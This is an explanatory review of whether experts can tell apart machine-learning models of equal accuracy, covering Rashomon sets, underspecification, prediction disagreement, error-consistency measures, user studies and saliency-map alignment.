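# Can human experts detect differences in AI model behaviour when predictive performance is similar?

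## Why models with the same accuracy can behave differently

A predictive model takes a description of a case, such as a chest X-ray or a loan application, and returns a guess about something unknown, such as a diagnosis or the chance of default. Developers mostly judge such models by accuracy, the share of right answers on a test set of cases with known answers that were not used in training. Because accuracy is an average over these cases, two models can have the same accuracy and still behave differently. They may get different cases wrong, use different evidence, react differently to changed inputs or, if they produce text, write in different styles.

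A person can notice a difference in behaviour between two models only if the difference exists and shows in something the person sees, such as predictions or explanations. The person must then perceive it and attribute it to the model rather than to chance or an odd batch of cases. Whether such differences exist is a question about models alone, and statisticians were already writing about it in 2001.

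### Matched accuracy and the Rashomon set

Two models have matched accuracy when they score the same, within a stated tolerance, on a named test set. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, express the condition through the gap between two scores:

$$|Acc(h_1, D) - Acc(h_2, D)| \le \epsilon$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the models, $D$ is the test set and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Choosing $\epsilon$ is hard because a test set is only a sample. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of BERT, a language model, on a small paraphrase task. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the whole population of such sentences. Most of the spread came from which sentences happened to be in the test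 set. For a larger version of BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so those runs did differ in quality. A one-point gap can therefore mean much more for one model than for another.

A related idea compares every candidate with the best one available. Take a class of models $F$, say all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let $L(f)$ be the loss of model $f$, a measure of its error. If $f^*$ has the lowest loss in the class, the Rashomon set is

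$$R(\epsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

or, in words, every model of the class whose loss exceeds the best by no more than $\epsilon$. Any two members match each other within $\epsilon$ on that loss. The converse fails, since two equally bad models match without belonging to the set.

The Rashomon effect is named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses to one crime tell very different stories about it. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used the name for a problem he often met in data analysis, that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five out of 30 variables for an equation, and many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gave three illustrative equations, no two of which share more than one variable. He also trained a small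 neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points, getting 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that an analyst therefore cannot determine from such data which model generated them.

Models with the same accuracy can behave differently largely because the data do not single out one model. If two variables are correlated, a model can rely on either and score about the same on a test set with the same correlation. Noise also increases the number of models that perform similarly. Whether a borrower defaults, for example, depends partly on events that no application form records, so even the best model makes many errors and many others do about as well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs, for specific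 cases, that noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets, which are sets of models with similar performance.

They also give an example from credit scoring. On a loan-default dataset from the American company FICO, several quite different kinds of model scored within about two points of one another, which is roughly how much each model's score varied between test samples. To find out which variables each model relied on, the researchers scrambled one variable at a time and recorded how much the model's loss rose.

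| Model | Test accuracy | Rise in loss: external risk estimate | Rise in loss: credit enquiries in last six months | Rise in loss: revolving-credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

A loan officer would presumably care whether a model relies mainly on existing card debt or on recent credit applications, but couldn't tell which from the accuracy column.

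### Underspecification

D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, reports that the problem gets worse as models improve, even though there might seem to be fewer ways of being right than of being roughly right. Progress in vision and language came from searching ever larger spaces of models, and those spaces contain many odd ways of scoring well. Some of them depend on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not a sound reason for it. For example, a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray would be a shortcut if sicker patients happened to go to that hospital.

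*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020; published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2022) examines this in working systems. The researchers call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong results on held-out data. Underspecification is a property of the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model, whereas a Rashomon set is defined for a class of models and a dataset. The team trained several copies of a model, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They confirmed that the copies scored alike on the usual test, then gave them a stress test, which evaluates a property that the usual test does not measure.

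*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports on models trained with different random seeds. Across fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet, the usual photograph benchmark, but 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the photographs. For models that grade eye disease from retinal photographs, the seed affected performance on a new type of camera more than the standard test results would suggest. For models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, it changed how much the predictions relied on the patient's physiology and how much on the way the hospital operates.

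### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) give the clearest numerical case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, which means they trained each copy of the existing model further, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same training examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting values of a small final layer varied.

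On the standard test, MNLI, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of items on average, a disagreement rate of about 7%. The researchers also tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose models that rely on word overlap. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear in both will answer that it does. On pairs like this, where the subject and object are swapped, the copies scored between 0% and 66%, with a mean of 19%, while guessing would give 50%.

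Other researchers later confirmed that this spread was not specific to the HANS sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that grouping the copies by their accuracy on overlap sentences gives essentially the same two groups as grouping them by their internal parameters. The relatively successful copies and the word-matching copies are in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low error with higher error between them.

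BERT is small and old by present standards. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) provides the nearest later evidence for large language models. It compared models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Models of comparable accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. These figures measure disagreement on ordinary questions, so they do not repeat the BERT result. The 60% floor also matches models only loosely, since some pairs above it may differ in accuracy by several points.

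Yang and Wang also show why the pattern of errors can matter more than the number, using a simulated drug trial in which software checks medical notes for side effects. Two simulated models were 93.6% and 93.8% accurate, but the first missed side effects mainly in the treated group and the second mainly in the comparison group. The drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0 (on the log-odds scale), while the estimates were 0.37 with the first model and 1.43 with the second. A third model was only 85% accurate but made its errors at random, and its estimate of 0.62 was closer to the true value than the first model's.

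Disagreements between language models may not always reflect a difference in character. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models that label texts for social scientists and finds that they disagree much more on texts where human coders also disagree. On those texts, most of the models also change their answers more readily when the prompt changes slightly. Yang and Wang compared answers produced with fixed prompts and deterministic decoding, which makes a model give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. This removes random variation between runs but not sensitivity to wording. The strongest models may also be growing more alike in their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier models judged which of two answers was better. They averaged 89% accuracy on one benchmark, and the mean correlation between their errors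 was 0.44, higher than among the weaker open-weight judges. The experiment does not identify the cause.

### Matched on the usual test, or on shifted data too

The BERT copies have similar accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs but not on swapped sentences. A linguist who watched two of them answer swapped sentences could probably tell them apart in minutes, but would be detecting a difference in accuracy, of as much as 66 points, that the usual test had missed. That difference is worth finding, but a better test set would have revealed it without a linguist, so it is weak evidence that people can detect differences in behaviour between models that are equally accurate.

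Under a stricter condition, the models' accuracy also matches on shifted data, meaning cases that differ systematically from those in training. The fifty image classifiers nearly meet this condition on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Their mean accuracy there was 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, yet *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports that pairs of them disagreed on 50.9% of the images. Low accuracy inflates that figure, since two classifiers can both be wrong and still pick different labels. Even so, anyone trying to tell the classifiers apart would need something other than their overall score on either collection.

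Models with the same overall accuracy can differ in how accurate they are for particular groups of patients. In a dermatology example that D'Amour and Heller describe, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy within particular skin types varied.

### What it means to detect a difference, and who is an expert

Suppose two models that look for pneumonia on X-rays have the same accuracy, but one relies on the hospital marker. "Detecting" the difference could mean four things. A radiologist might recognise which model produced a given output more often than chance. A forced-choice test, in which participants must pick from a fixed set of answers, suits this because the chance rate is known (50% with two options). The radiologist might judge which model is better for a purpose, such as use in a clinic with no such markers. The radiologist might go further and describe how the models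 differ, by identifying that one responds to the marker. Or the radiologist might rely on them differently, overruling the marker-dependent model more often when it is likely to be wrong, perhaps without being able to say why.

A person can have one of these four abilities without the others. Someone may recognise a chatbot by its long sentences without knowing whether it is the better one. Someone else may stop trusting a model, and so rely on it less, because its errors happened to come early, without having any insight into the model. A study that measures one of the abilities therefore provides little evidence about the rest.

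"Expert" can also mean different things. A domain expert has training in the task that the model performs, as a radiologist has for X-rays. A machine-learning expert knows how models work but may know nothing about reading X-rays. Many experiments use neither and instead pay members of the public online, usually called crowdworkers, whose judgements can differ from those of experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines human judgements of which of two model answers is better. In one dataset, the expert majority and the crowd majority picked opposite winners in 9.2% of the comparisons. These disagreements were about as common for closely matched models as for widely separated ones. Averaged over all comparisons, both groups ranked the six models identically, so crowdworkers may be adequate for ranking models overall but still mislead about individual comparisons.

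Predictions alone may not reveal what evidence a model used, so researchers often add an explanation, which is information shown to a person about why the model gave an output. A common kind is the feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to the prediction. For a loan application, it might be a list with card debt at the top. When the scores are drawn over an image or a text, the result is a saliency map, such as an X-ray with the influential regions in red. An explanation is faithful when it reflects what the model actually used, and plausible when it fits what the person already believes. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a map that highlights the lung when the model relied on a marker in the image is plausible but unfaithful, and it could reassure a radiologist who should be worried. Alignment is how far an explanation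 agrees with the evidence a human would cite, so it bears only on plausibility.

Ganesh and colleagues report that equally good models often produce conflicting feature attributions, and warn that this could confuse clinicians. The conflict could also help someone tell two models apart, provided the attributions are faithful.

### Why it matters to the people being judged

When two equally accurate models disagree about a person's loan or bail decision, the outcome depends on which model the institution happened to pick. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, cite estimates that the choice among equally good models affects 44% of test cases for linear models and 69.4% for decision trees in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending among American defendants.

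Their own study examined how laypeople view this. They told 358 American crowdworkers about a model for one of eight uses, such as tumour detection, tax audits or airline upgrades, and asked how fair it seemed. Participants then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but disagreed with the first on some cases, and they rated the first model again. The average rating did not change detectably (p = 0.703), but two of its components shifted slightly. Ratings of the outcomes fell by 0.12 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the model rose by 0.13. Because the researchers told participants that the models differed, the study did not test whether people could detect the difference themselves.

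Participants had firmer views about remedies. When they chose between pairs of remedies, they picked "let a human expert decide" 79.5% of the times it was offered, and a random choice only 27.9%. For tumour detection, more than 80% had proposed a human decision-maker before they saw any list of options. Meyer and colleagues doubt that this can work where a large share of predictions depends on the choice of model, because sending all those cases to people would cancel the savings that justified the software. The remedy also depends on the expert being able to judge which of two equally accurate models to believe, which the survey did not test.

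## What predictions alone reveal

An expert choosing between two equally accurate models may see only their predictions. How much the expert can learn from these depends on how often the models disagree, and highly accurate models can't disagree often.

### How often equally accurate models can disagree

Two models can give different answers to a case only if at least one of them is wrong. If both have accuracy $a$, each is wrong on a share $1-a$ of the cases, so their disagreement rate $d$ obeys

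$$d \le 2(1-a)$$

The share of cases on which two equally accurate models disagree is at most twice their error rate, and they reach this limit when they never err on the same case. At 95% accuracy the limit is 10% of cases, and at 99% it is 2%, so two very accurate models must agree on nearly all cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a more general version, in which one model may be less accurate than the other by up to $\epsilon$. The limit is then twice the better model's error rate, plus $\epsilon$. In the paper's example, four linear classifiers each label 100 points with 75% accuracy. Each errs on a different quarter of the points, so any two disagree on 50, which is the limit.

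Real pairs of models can disagree far less often than the maximum possible at their accuracy. The hundred copies of BERT disagreed on about 7% of ordinary sentence pairs, while the maximum at their accuracy of roughly 84% was about 32%.

If there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. Both get the same credit for the cases they agree on, so equal totals mean that each must win exactly half of the disagreements. Counting correct answers over the whole test set therefore can't separate the models, and only the pattern of errors can. (With three or more possible answers, both models can also be wrong in different ways. The limit still holds, but the even split applies only to cases that exactly one model gets right.)

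Suppose two models check the same 1,000 X-rays for pneumonia. Each is right about 950 and wrong about 50, including 30 that both models get wrong.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 930 | 20 |
| Model A wrong | 20 | 30 |

The models disagree on 40 X-rays, or 4%. A radiologist who works with both of them will see far fewer than 1,000 cases before forming an opinion. If cases arrive at random, the chance that a batch of $n$ contains at least one disagreement is $1 - 0.96^n$. For 20 cases this is about 56%, so the models give identical answers in the other 44% of batches. The chance reaches 95% at 74 cases, but the radiologist can still expect only about three disagreements, too few to show much of a pattern.

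Small batches can also make one model look better than the other when it is not. In about 48% of batches of 20 cases, one model gets more right because the few cases on which the models disagree happen to split unevenly. A radiologist who preferred that model would be responding to noise.

All of this assumes the radiologist sees only a label. Many models also output a probability, and two models that agree on every label can differ in their probabilities on every case. For example, 0.55 and 0.95 both count as "pneumonia" if the cut-off is 0.5. A radiologist who sees the probabilities may therefore notice a difference much sooner, but it may only mean that one model is more confident overall, with both models least confident on the same X-rays.

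### Whether two models make the same errors

A raw disagreement rate is hard to interpret because it depends on accuracy. Two models that are 95% accurate must agree at least 90% of the time on a two-class task, while two that are 60% accurate could agree as little as 20% of the time. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for this. They record only whether each model was right or wrong on each case. The observed overlap $c_{obs}$ is the share of cases on which both were right or both were wrong. The overlap that chance alone would produce, for models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, is

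$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the excess over chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

This is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters. It equals 1 when the two models err on exactly the same cases, 0 when their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and less than 0 when they overlap less than that. For the two X-ray models, $c_{obs}$ is 0.96 and $c_{exp}$ is 0.905, so $\kappa$ is about 0.58. The table shows how the figures change with the number of shared errors when both models are 95% accurate.

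| Shared errors, out of 50 each | Disagreement rate | Error consistency | Chance of a disagreement in 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 40 | 2% | 0.79 | 33% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.58 | 56% |
| 2.5 (the average if errors are independent) | 9.5% | 0 | 86% |
| 0 | 10% | −0.05 | 88% |

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 standard image classifiers and to people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories. Some pictures were line drawings, some were silhouettes, and some combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The classifiers were very similar in which pictures they got wrong. The highest value on the line drawings was 0.793, between two classifiers with different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. On the pictures with conflicting textures, people had an average error consistency of 0.331 with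 one another but only 0.068 with ResNet-50. People were also more accurate than the classifiers (75% against 54% on silhouettes, for example), so the comparisons between people and classifiers were not matched for accuracy, although $\kappa$ adjusts for the gap.

If two X-ray models were as consistent with each other as the closest pair of classifiers, they would make about 40 of their 50 errors on the same cases, and most batches of 20 cases would contain no disagreement. The 50.9% disagreement on ObjectNet is not comparable with these figures, because error consistency counts two different wrong labels as agreement.

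Two models with high error consistency may still work differently. Geirhos and colleagues point out that Quicksort and Mergesort use different procedures to sort a list but always return the same result. Similarly, if the hospital marker appeared on exactly those X-rays that showed pneumonia, a model that relied on the marker and one that relied on the lungs could make identical predictions. Even an expert radiologist would then need other cases or other information to tell the models apart.

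Estimates of $\kappa$ are also less precise than they look. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers have not always reported confidence intervals for $\kappa$, and recommends bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing cases at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating $\kappa$ each time. For the two X-ray models, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.70. This is wide for a test of 1,000 cases because only 70 of them involve an error by either model.

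### Conflicting predictions within a Rashomon set

Error consistency describes one pair of models, but a developer often picks one model from a whole Rashomon set of near-equals. Marx and colleagues define two measures of how much that choice matters. Both start from a baseline model $h_0$, normally the most accurate one, and its rivals in the Rashomon set, $S_\epsilon$. For $n$ cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

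$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the models disagree on the case and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with one rival. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one rival disagrees with the baseline, and it can be a different rival each time. Among the four classifiers with 75% accuracy, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

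The 44% already quoted for linear models on COMPAS is a measure of ambiguity. At the same tolerance of one percentage point, Marx and colleagues also found a discrepancy of over 17%. The discrepancy is more relevant to someone comparing two models, because no single pair has to disagree on anything close to 44% of cases. But it is a worst case, since the researchers searched for the linear classifier that disagreed most with the baseline. Two models that a developer chose for ordinary reasons would probably disagree less.

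Some of these disagreements may also be trivial. If one model gives a defendant a 49% chance of reoffending and another gives 51%, a cut-off at 50% turns almost identical estimates into opposite predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) deals with this by redefining both measures for risk scores, so that they count a case only if its estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, drop the cut-off altogether and measure how widely the probabilities for a case $x$ vary among the good models:

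$$m(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sup_{P}\, \inf_{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\, D_{KL}(h(x)\,\|\,q)$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution is from another. The calculation finds the distribution $q$ closest on average to all the models' outputs, then weights the models, through $P$, to make that average distance as large as possible. The result is 1 if every model gives the same probabilities. It equals the number of classes if, for each class, some model gives that class a probability of 1. If two models give probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, the result is 1.0002. If they give 0.1 and 0.9, it is about 1.45.

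In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler measure for each person, the conflict ratio. It is the share of good models that make the less common prediction for that person, so it runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. They define $\delta$-ambiguity as the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a threshold $\delta$. With $\delta = 0$, this is the share of people on whom the models are not unanimous. On the COMPAS data, an algorithm that lists every sufficiently good small decision tree found over two million trees, which disagreed on 52% of the defendants. Just 500 trees trained in the ordinary way disagreed on 43.5%.

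The researchers also found that varying the training data reveals more conflict than varying only settings such as the random seed. They generated artificial data in which no model could classify half the cases better than by guessing. Ten thousand trees trained on one sample missed much of this uncertainty, while 200 trees trained on resampled data captured most of it. However, in this experiment and in one on American employment data, they counted models as similar if they scored within ten percentage points of the best. The best model on the employment data scored 77.6%, so models scoring as low as about 68% were included, and some of the conflict there must come from worse models.

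Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to report on performance for specific persons, and that conflict ratios would help them comply. They recommend that organisations bring in human oversight or reconsider using the system where the ratio is high. An official can use the ratio to identify which cases depend on the choice of model, but not to determine which model is right.

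### What people make of different errors

Two models with equal accuracy can make different kinds of errors, and people may react to this difference without comparing the models. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an email assistant that highlighted sentences requesting a meeting. The errors of one version were mostly false alarms, while those of the other were mostly missed requests. Each version classified ten of 20 emails correctly.

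| | False-alarm version | Missed-request version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Perceived accuracy after use (scale from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps) | 7.09 | 5.75 |
| Acceptance after use (seven-point scale) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

The researchers recruited 400 crowdworkers, gave each of them one version, and analysed the 325 who passed the attention checks. Participants rated the version with more false alarms as more accurate, by the equivalent of 13.4 percentage points, and were more willing to use it (p < 0.001 for both). The researchers had expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alarms, as practitioners commonly assume. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that participants favoured the other version because users can ignore a false alarm with almost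 no effort, whereas after a missed request they have to read the email more carefully and schedule the meeting by hand.

In half of the conditions, a display told people beforehand that the assistant was right 50% of the time. Other conditions explained how it worked or let people adjust it. Among the 44 people who got no such preparation, acceptance of the false-alarm version barely changed during use, from 6.07 to 6.02, while acceptance of the other version fell from 5.38 to 4.56. These groups were small and started from different levels, so the changes are more informative than the final ratings.

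The two versions had exactly the same accuracy but left users with different amounts of work. The counts in the table imply that the false-alarm version received seven genuine meeting requests and the other version received 13. People using the other version therefore had nearly twice as many meetings to arrange and got less help with them. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. It does suggest that impressions of accuracy depend on how much trouble errors cause the user, which would make them a poor guide to whether two models are equally accurate. Participants weren't asked how the versions differed and didn't know there were two.

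### Learning where a model fails

A person who works with a model for long enough may learn which cases it gets wrong, and could then tell it apart from a model that fails on different cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) tested how well people learn this from predictions and feedback. Crowdworkers watched objects pass along a simulated production line while an AI system called Marvin classified each one as defective or not. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned four cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer and earn nothing. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so participants could learn only when to distrust Marvin, not how to spot defects themselves.

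In the simplest conditions, Marvin's mistakes followed a fixed rule. For example, it might fail on every small circle and nothing else. People could learn such rules, but slowly. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 or so rounds, before settling on the full rule. Scores were lower when the rule had two parts (such as "red squares or small circles") than when it had one, and they generally fell as the objects gained more visible features.

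Bansal and colleagues then made the failures less regular. Participants still improved with practice when Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and right on all others. When it was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of participants who chose the better action stayed close to 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of this result. If Marvin is wrong about 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its judgement of such an object earns only one cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with four cents if it is never wrong about them. A participant who had learned the rule perfectly would have had little reason to act on it. Each condition also had only 25 participants. The researchers excluded participants with scores in the bottom quarter, which probably makes people look better at learning than they are.

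Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can lead to different results when people work with them. But their comparison of regular and irregular failures did not hold accuracy fixed, because Marvin was right more often when it erred on only 70% of the objects that fitted the rule. Each participant also worked with only one system. The experiment therefore provides evidence about which patterns of error people can learn, but not about whether they can distinguish two equally accurate models. It suggests that a radiologist in the X-ray example might eventually notice if all 20 of the errors that only model A makes were on X-rays from portable machines. Noticing would be much harder if model A were only somewhat more likely to err on portable X-rays.

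### Showing people only the disagreements

A radiologist comparing the two X-ray models would have to look at about 500 random cases to see 20 disagreements. Someone who has run both models on past X-rays can find the disagreements without knowing the correct diagnoses, and show the radiologist only those cases.

Selecting cases this way makes it easier to see how the two models differ, but harder to judge how good they are. Each model is still right in about half of the selected cases, so the radiologist can't rank them by counting correct answers, and both appear to be about 50% accurate when their real accuracy is 95%. The selection also leaves out the 30 errors that the models share, which a hospital would want to know about before using either model.

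Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, tested this approach with reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Their method, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent play while checking at every step what the other would do. When their choices differ, the second agent branches off and plays on its own for a few steps. The program records where it ends up, returns it to the branching point and continues. It then ranks the disagreements by how differently the two branches turned out, using both agents' estimates of how good each final position is, and shows the top five as short videos with both agents on screen. The researchers compared this with an older method, HIGHLIGHTS, which makes a separate video of each agent at the moments when its choice of action matters most. Two good agents may share the same crucial moments and act identically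 in them, which makes their HIGHLIGHTS videos look alike.

In the first experiment, 74 crowdworkers watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river, and picked the better player from each of three pairs. Participants who saw the disagreements chose correctly more often than those who saw the separate videos, and the difference was statistically significant for every pair. Many people who saw the separate videos misjudged the best agent. Some called it indecisive, apparently because of one clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs.

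These agents were not matched in performance. Their average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000, so in two of the three pairs one agent scored at least twice as much as the other. In the closest pair, where scores differed by 10%, the benefit of seeing disagreements was still significant (p = 0.018). But each score was an average over only ten games, so the higher-scoring agent in that pair may not have been better.

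The second experiment tested whether people could identify differences in behaviour rather than skill. Amitai and Amir trained three agents to drive on a motorway, rewarding each for different behaviour, such as driving fast in the right-hand lane or keeping away from other cars. Forty-five crowdworkers watched videos made by both methods and said which agent showed more of a given trait. The researchers left out the comparison between the two most similar agents and did not report whether the three performed equally well by any common standard.

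The results here were mixed. Participants did better with the disagreement videos on one pair (p = 0.014), but mainly because the separate video of one agent happened to show it only in the lane the other agent preferred. They did somewhat worse with the disagreement videos on one question about the other pair, but not significantly. In those clips, an agent trained to keep its distance had an empty lane ahead and drove fast, which made it look less careful than it was. Five clips are a small sample, even when an algorithm selects them well. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the two methods in either experiment, so those who judged the Frogger agents more accurately were not noticeably surer of their answers.

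A later paper, *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), builds on the same procedure by collecting the situations each agent reaches a set number of steps after a disagreement. Comparing those situations is a way to describe each agent's preferences, which someone watching the videos would otherwise have to infer from a few examples.

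## What explanations reveal that predictions do not

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most influenced a model's prediction, so it could quickly distinguish two X-ray models that make identical predictions. It would highlight the corner of the image for a model that relies on the hospital marker, and the chest for one that relies on the lungs. But researchers have found several ways in which these maps can misrepresent what a model relies on.

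### Comparing a saliency map with a region marked by a person

A person can inspect only a few saliency maps, and those may not be typical. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) automates the comparison across whole datasets. The calculation starts with a region that matters to people, such as the mouth for recognising a smile. It represents this region as a mask $H$, a grid the size of the image with a 1 for each pixel inside the region and a 0 for each pixel outside.

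Next, a saliency method gives every pixel a score $S$ for its influence on the model's answer. Bang and colleagues used Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM. Vanilla Gradients measures how much the model's output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM makes a similar calculation at the last layer of the network that still records where things are in the image, so its maps are smoother but coarser. Keeping only the pixels that pass a threshold, such as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, turns the map into a second mask, $S'$.

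Intersection over union is the area that the two masks share, divided by the area that they cover together. For image $i$,

$$IoU_i = \frac{|H_i \cap S'_i|}{|H_i \cup S'_i|}$$

It runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical masks. If the mouth covers 400 pixels and the salient region covers 600, with 250 in common, the union is 750 pixels and the score is 0.33. The pointing game ignores everything except the most salient pixel, $p^*_i$, and checks whether it lies inside the human region:

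$$PG_i = \mathbb{1}[H_i(p^*_i) = 1], \qquad p^*_i = \arg\max_p S_i(p)$$

Explanation alignment is the average of either score, written $A_i$, over the $N$ images of a dataset:

$$EA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

The pointing game score is the share of images in which the most salient point falls in the region. A model that relies on one corner of the mouth gets a low intersection over union, even though its evidence is sound, but a perfect score in the pointing game. But a single stray pixel can decide the pointing game result for an image, and a large region is more likely to contain the most salient point by chance.

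Nobody looks at the maps during this calculation. The scores can show that two models' explanations differ, but testing whether a person would notice the difference requires experiments with participants.

### Three smile classifiers

Bang and colleagues trained three copies of a smile classifier on the same celebrity photographs, balanced so that hair colour did not predict whether a person was smiling. Each copy was 92% or 93% accurate. The table gives the share of test photographs in which the most salient point of the Grad-CAM map fell in each region.

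| Model | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Hair | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% | >99.9% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

Model A appears to rely on the mouth, model B on the nose and model C on both. The skin region contains most of the face, so it doesn't help distinguish the models. Intersection over union shows a similar pattern, with mouth scores of 0.31 for model A, 0.02 for model B and 0.15 for model C.

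These differences are large for models with similar accuracy, but they may make the location of the evidence seem more precise than it is, because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and the nose is next to the mouth. Bang and colleagues suggest that someone who expects people to wear masks could choose a model that relies on features other than the mouth. Model B would be an odd choice, though, since a mask normally covers the nose too.

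The same calculation can show that a model relies on a shortcut. Bang and colleagues added a coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one model on pictures in which the colour matched the digit and a second on pictures in which the colour was random. When the colours matched, the first model was 99.6% accurate and the second 98.1%. But the most salient point fell on the digit in 4.8% of pictures for the first model and 69.9% for the second. When the colours were random, the first model's accuracy fell to 46.1%.

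They got a similar result with a smile classifier trained on photographs in which hair colour almost always predicted whether the person was smiling. It scored 93.6% on test photographs with a similar bias, compared with 91.8% for a classifier trained on balanced photographs, but its most salient point never fell on the mouth. But a low score for the mouth doesn't prove that a model has learned such a shortcut. Model B scored almost as low because it relied on the nose, and anyone who compared the maps only with the mouth would have grouped it with the classifier that relied on hair.

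Bang and colleagues then measured alignment for 195 image classifiers and found, contrary to their expectation, that better-aligned classifiers did not transfer better to new data. Each classifier had to sort the small pictures of the CIFAR-100 collection into 100 categories after a single example of each category. The researchers suggest that the pictures, which mostly contain a single object, may be too simple for alignment to matter. The colour-trained model did fail on new data, but the researchers had designed those data to break its shortcut. A person who prefers the model whose maps look right is therefore not necessarily choosing the one that will work better on new data.

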